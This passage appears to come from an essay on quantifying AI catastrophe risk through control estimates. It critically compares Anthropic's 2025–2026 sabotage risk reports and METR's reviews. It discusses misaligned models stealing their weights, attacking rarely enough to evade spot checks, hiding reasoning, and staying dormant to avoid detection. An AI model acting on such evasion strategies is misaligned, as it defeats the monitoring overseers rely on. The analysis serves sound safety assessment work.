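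A track record can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart would still take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

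A control estimate has some advantages over these forecasts. The catastrophe can be much more specific than extinction, such as the theft of a model's weights. The developer can count opportunities, run attacks and measure how many the safeguards catch. The developer must still extrapolate from these measurements to a real deployment, with much weaker theory than astronomers have, but can check parts of the extrapolation. The problem with track records is also smaller for catch rates, because each test attack produces an outcome. By the reasoning in the thought experiment, it takes about ten thousand forecasts under the first scoring rule to expose a forecaster who never goes below 10%, and running that many test attacks is feasible.

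The objection applies fully to P(hostile) and almost fully to the attack rate. Suppose reasonable people put P(hostile) anywhere from 1% to 50%, an invented range. If the risk given a hostile model is 5.3%, the overall risk is between 0.05% and 2.7%. Running more test attacks can't narrow that fiftyfold range. If the estimate has to show that the risk is below 0.1%, whether it does depends on which guess for P(hostile) the analyst accepts.

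Comparisons of risk with and without a safeguard are less sensitive to uncertainty about P(hostile) than estimates of absolute risk. If a developer stops at the first catch, a safeguard that turns half of the uncaught successes into catches halves the overall risk whether P(hostile) is 1% or 50%. Two people who disagree about P(hostile) can therefore agree that the safeguard halves the risk, though they may still disagree about whether it is worth using.

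Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject its assumptions. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They also want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a number. That is easier when an estimate has separate inputs, because a critic who accepts the catch rate but disputes the attack rate can change the attack rate and recalculate the final probability.

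In an online reply to the essay, one reader points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. Another reader argues that the probability of an AI disaster has no clear meaning unless the forecaster specifies what people do to prevent it. Control estimates largely avoid this second problem because each is made for a particular model, with particular safeguards and a stated response if the model is caught misbehaving.

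*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more general answer, using the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a rough estimate when a decision is due, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A developer can also often delay a deployment to collect better evidence, as NASA could have delayed the launch.

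### Expert judgement and bounds

An analyst has two main ways to handle an input that nobody can measure. One is to have experts estimate it through a structured procedure, and the other is to replace it with an upper bound.

In structured elicitation, several experts separately answer precisely worded questions, usually with a range. The organiser tests their ranges on questions with known answers, and may give more weight to the experts who do well. The experts can then compare reasons and revise their answers. Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of elicitation, with calibration and an explicit statement of the uncertainty, over impressionistic guesses. For a control estimate, the organiser could ask the experts to predict the result of the next red-team exercise. Good predictions would support their estimates of u in a new deployment, but would support their estimates of P(hostile)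 much less.

Winkler and colleagues show how to turn such answers into a distribution, and how much the answers can change the result. In their example, a new drug's predecessor caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. They take 0.15% as the expected rate for the new drug and assume a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with parameters 0.042 and 27.96 fits both judgements. After 167 patients take the new drug without a serious reaction, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. The prior judgements account for the sixteenfold difference, so a reader who doesn't trust them should use the higher figure.

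Bounds rely less on opinion. A developer that stops at the first catch can use the ceiling of 1 − S without forecasting the model's intentions. If the safeguards caught all 300 test attacks, the 95% upper bound on 1 − S is about 1% for independent attacks, or 5.5% with the clustering described earlier.

However, the bound may be too high to be useful. To get it down to 0.1% without any judgement about P(hostile), the red team would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all of which were caught. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, it would need about 16,500 attacks on 1,650 tasks. If everyone accepts that P(hostile) is at most 20%, the red team would need only 600 independent attacks, or 3,300 at ten correlated runs per task.

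These numbers cover only sampling error. Running thousands more test attacks would not remove the error that comes from applying the test's S to the deployment.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for the most serious events. A developer could do the same by requiring that no single agent ever has enough access to copy the weights on its own, and estimating probabilities for the remaining harms. The fixed requirement doesn't depend on an estimate of P(hostile), but the developer still has to verify that the restriction works.

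## How published risk reports reach their conclusions

The calculation in the preceding sections produces a probability. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's assessment of four AI companies examine many of the same inputs but state their conclusions in words such as "very low".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic (2025) began with the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the model Claude Opus 4. It assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company made three general claims about Opus 4:

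- It is unreliable at complex work that takes more than tens of minutes.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then assessed nine pathways to catastrophic harm, such as the model stealing its own weights. For each, it considered how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's ability to detect and respond to an attempt. The evidence was stronger against harms that need long, hidden work than against harms that a single action could cause. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

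Some of the evidence came from tests much like control evaluations. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task during legitimate work without getting caught, and Anthropic could not get it to do so competently. Another tested whether the model could attack rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough that at least one attack was likely. Opus 4 did very badly under the conditions most like a real deployment with occasional monitoring. But Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, so the true u could be higher than these tests suggest.

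*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot safety case as six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. Such a case is usually planned around the model's capabilities, its goals and how well the developer controls it. Bowman found this plan inadequate for current models, and the pilot relied on a few dozen smaller claims instead.

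Anthropic published several more risk reports in 2026. The table below compares three of them with the pilot. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", both of which Anthropic's staff use heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Report | Main model | Pathways to harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
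| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 8 | Low |

In April, Anthropic assessed separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It considered the model its best-aligned so far, but also much more capable than earlier models and used with more autonomy. The risk can therefore rise even as the model's behaviour improves. For example, if attempts became half as likely but three times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise by half. Anthropic gave no figure for either change.

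Anthropic also had little data on some of its safeguards. It checks training environments for flaws that might reward bad behaviour, but it had not measured how well this check works and knew that the check had missed some problems. Three days after publishing the April report, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had tested only one key component of its system for monitoring training. As with the factors of d, good results for one component don't give a catch rate for the whole system.

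In June, Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The summary rated alignment risk as "low", but a later section gave the intended rating, "very low". Numbers can be misprinted too, but a reader who has the inputs can find the mistake by recalculating.

### Why the rating rose in August

According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded in the August report that its arguments pointed to a very low risk, but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a UK AISI evaluation in late July as the main reason. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5, without the normal safeguards and with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report.

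Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this can't be used as an attack rate. The figure combines several models, and a cybersecurity challenge without safeguards is very different from everyday work. Over the running example's million opportunities, that rate would mean about 82,000 attacks.

The incidents can still reduce confidence in the whole argument, and Anthropic used them this way. Its later system card for Mythos 5.1 gives Anthropic's "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" as the reason. The previous section's correction for flawed arguments can quantify this. Suppose the calculated risk is 0.1%, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed. If the chance of a flaw rises from 2% to 10%, the total risk rises from 0.3% to 1.1%, although the calculated risk hasn't changed. These inputs are illustrative, and Anthropic has not published its own.

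Reviewers disagree about whether the new rating is too cautious or not cautious enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's post, presents the increase as a precaution that Anthropic's own reasoning doesn't require. thezvi thinks the arguments never supported "very low" and leans towards "medium".

### What the ratings measure

The four ratings are hard to compare because Anthropic changed what it was rating. In February, it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" and also left out harm through outside customers, because few of them had access to the model.

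Such changes can affect an estimate considerably. In the earlier example of permanent data loss, the total risk was 1.5%, and leaving out mistakes would reduce it to 1.1% without making anyone safer. However, both April changes narrowed the scope, so they can't explain why Anthropic rated the risk as higher than before.

The size of the harm is also unclear. Anthropic's example of a contribution to a catastrophe is an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Suppose this likelihood is 4% without sabotage and 6% with it. If there is a 1% chance of sabotage on that scale, the model adds only 0.02 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe.

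"Very low" could describe either figure, although 1% is 50 times 0.02 points. The pilot's definition concerns harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe, so it fits the 1%. The August definition, which thezvi summarises as the total expected catastrophic harm remaining after mitigation, is closer to the 0.02 points.

A rating can also refer to one company or to the whole industry. If five companies each independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk across the industry would be 4.9%. Anthropic's February report distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but its summary table gives only one rating for each threat.

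### The August argument as a calculation

Of the four reports, the August one comes closest to a formula. According to thezvi, Anthropic divides the risk it covers into three parts:

- harm from known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists
- harm from severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that appears across a broad range of situations
- harm from severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that appears only in particular contexts

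For each part, the risk is

P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left after mitigation

thezvi points out that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic describes them in words, so the result depends on how a reader interprets those words. The table gives two invented interpretations. For simplicity, it treats the harm as a single catastrophe and assumes that widespread severe misalignment always leads to one unless the company intervenes.

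| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Lower interpretation | Higher interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low, and mitigation is likely | 1% × 10% = 0.10% | 5% × 30% = 1.5% |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence, and mitigation is likely | 1% × 10% = 0.10% | 5% × 30% = 1.5% |
| Unknown, widespread | Very unlikely to exist, and mitigation is somewhat likely | 0.1% × 30% = 0.03% | 1% × 45% = 0.45% |
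| Total | | 0.23% | 3.5% |

Both interpretations of the same judgements are reasonable, but their totals differ by a factor of 15. If the highest acceptable risk were 1%, the deployment would pass under one and fail under the other.

These totals exclude misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for example by tampering with the training data. Anthropic rates that risk as "low". thezvi notes that the overall risk must then be at least "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If "low" means 1% under the lower interpretation and 5% under the higher one, the totals rise to 1.2% and 8.5%. This risk then makes up more than half of the total in both cases, so it would deserve as much attention as the other three parts combined.

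### A claim that supports the others

Much of the August argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to plan and act against the company without leaving evidence. Thezvi reports that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

In the April report, Anthropic similarly argued that it would have expected to see warning signs if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals. It also accepted that a model could, in principle, do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught.

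A lack of warning signs is more reassuring if a hostile model would be likely to produce them. Suppose P(hostile) starts at 20% and a benign model never produces a warning sign. If a hostile model has a 90% chance of producing one, seeing none lowers P(hostile) to 2.4%. If the chance is 30%, P(hostile) falls only to 15%. An analyst who misjudges a model's covert capabilities can therefore be wrong about P(hostile) by a factor of six.

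This dependence also makes a set of separate claims look stronger than it is. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if three of the claims were wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and this would make all three wrong, the chance is about 5%. Adding a fourth claim that also assumes the model lacks these capabilities would barely reduce it.

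### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave METR the public and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to Bowman, METR disputed some details but agreed with the report's conclusion.

In February 2026, Anthropic produced a *Sabotage Risk Report* for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in addition to its company-wide report. METR reviewed the version dated 11 February and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the evidence was generally clearly represented, but that more analysis would improve some parts.

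METR was more critical of the company-wide report's section on automated research, which argues that the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research and development is very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. This doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, since an estimate can be correct even if the argument for it is inadequate. But a developer can't rely on the estimate until someone provides a better argument.

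METR also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. But METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. The original review is useful for judging future reports because it helps outsiders learn how often the company's own first analysis needs correcting.

These reviews depend on Anthropic sharing confidential material. The company also asked METR to comment on the redactions in the pilot. For the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review but did not, according to thezvi. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic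 withheld the details of the main known weaknesses from the public version, so outsiders can't estimate how much those weaknesses lower d.

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the means, motive and opportunity of agents at four companies, and found that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. This is more specific than a rating of "low" because it names an outcome and limits its scale. But a plausible outcome could have a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and METR gives no attack rate to narrow that down. Outsiders also can't fully check the finding, because the companies could redact details.

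### Which inputs the reports contain

The next table shows how the public versions treat each input to the calculation. "Judged" means the report relies on a reasoned opinion, and "partly measured" means it also gives figures for some of the factors.

| Input | Pilot, 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | METR's four-company report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(hostile) | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged |
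| Opportunities (N) | Judged from how staff and customers use the model | Judged from heavy internal use | Judged from heavy internal use | Judged from heavy internal use | Missing from the public summary |
| Attack rate (a) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Catch rate (d) | Mostly judged | Mostly judged | Partly measured | Partly measured | Judged |
| Uncaught success rate (u) | Judged, with tests of the model's abilities | Judged, with tests of the model's abilities | Judged, with tests of the model's abilities | Judged, with tests of the model's abilities | Judged |
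| Response to a catch | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged | Judged |
| Uncertainty | In words | In words | In words | In words, and used to raise the rating | In words |

A developer that stops at the first catch could use the ceiling of 1 − S without knowing the attack rate. But it would need d and u from attacks on the same tasks, which tests of a model's general abilities don't provide.

The number of opportunities would be much easier to add. Anthropic published counts of its agents' activity in September, after the August report. If readers also knew the share of tasks that give access to the weights, they could roughly estimate the number of opportunities for weight theft.

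### The case for words and the case for numbers

Anthropic's best reason for avoiding a number is that, as it said in the pilot, it did not think the pathways were understood well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. Publishing an average of their guesses would have hidden that disagreement. A Redwood Research author had the related worry that a control evaluation can't mechanically produce a reliable bound.

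Critics can also object to specific parts of a written argument. METR could dispute the section on automated research without producing its own estimate of the risk. If Anthropic had published only a probability of 0.5%, METR would have had much less to review. A company that has to stay below a numerical limit may also be tempted to adjust the input that is hardest for outsiders to check, which would usually be P(hostile).

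But the same company can also choose a reassuring word, and outsiders would find that even harder to challenge. thezvi observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so when he leans towards "medium" and Anthropic chooses "low", they may disagree about the danger or only about the meaning of the words. If both wrote 3%, the disagreement would disappear. If Anthropic wrote 0.5% and he wrote 5%, they could check which input caused the tenfold difference.

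Numbers also let readers track the risk over time. "Very low, but higher than for previous models" could mean that the risk rose by a tenth or that it rose tenfold. After a few such reports, the risk could be many times higher even though the company described each increase as small.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable also requires numbers. In February, Anthropic concluded that, with low risks from each threat, its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. Such a test compares the expected harm with the benefits. If the benefits justified a risk of catastrophe of up to, say, 1%, a company would need to know whether its "low" risk was closer to 0.2% or 3.5%.

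A company can publish both a written argument and a number. The objection in the pilot was to a precise estimate, so Anthropic could define each rating as a range instead. For example, "very low" might mean a risk below 0.1% a year, "low" 0.1% to 1%, and "medium" 1% to 10%. Its staff would then have to agree only on a range, and readers could check whether the ratings of the parts were consistent with the rating of the whole.

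Even a range that wide can be too precise. In the previous section's example, estimates of P(hostile) from 1% to 50% gave an overall risk between 0.05% and 2.7%, which overlaps all three ranges. A company in that position could publish the whole interval and identify P(hostile) as the reason it is so wide, rather than use a single word that omits both.
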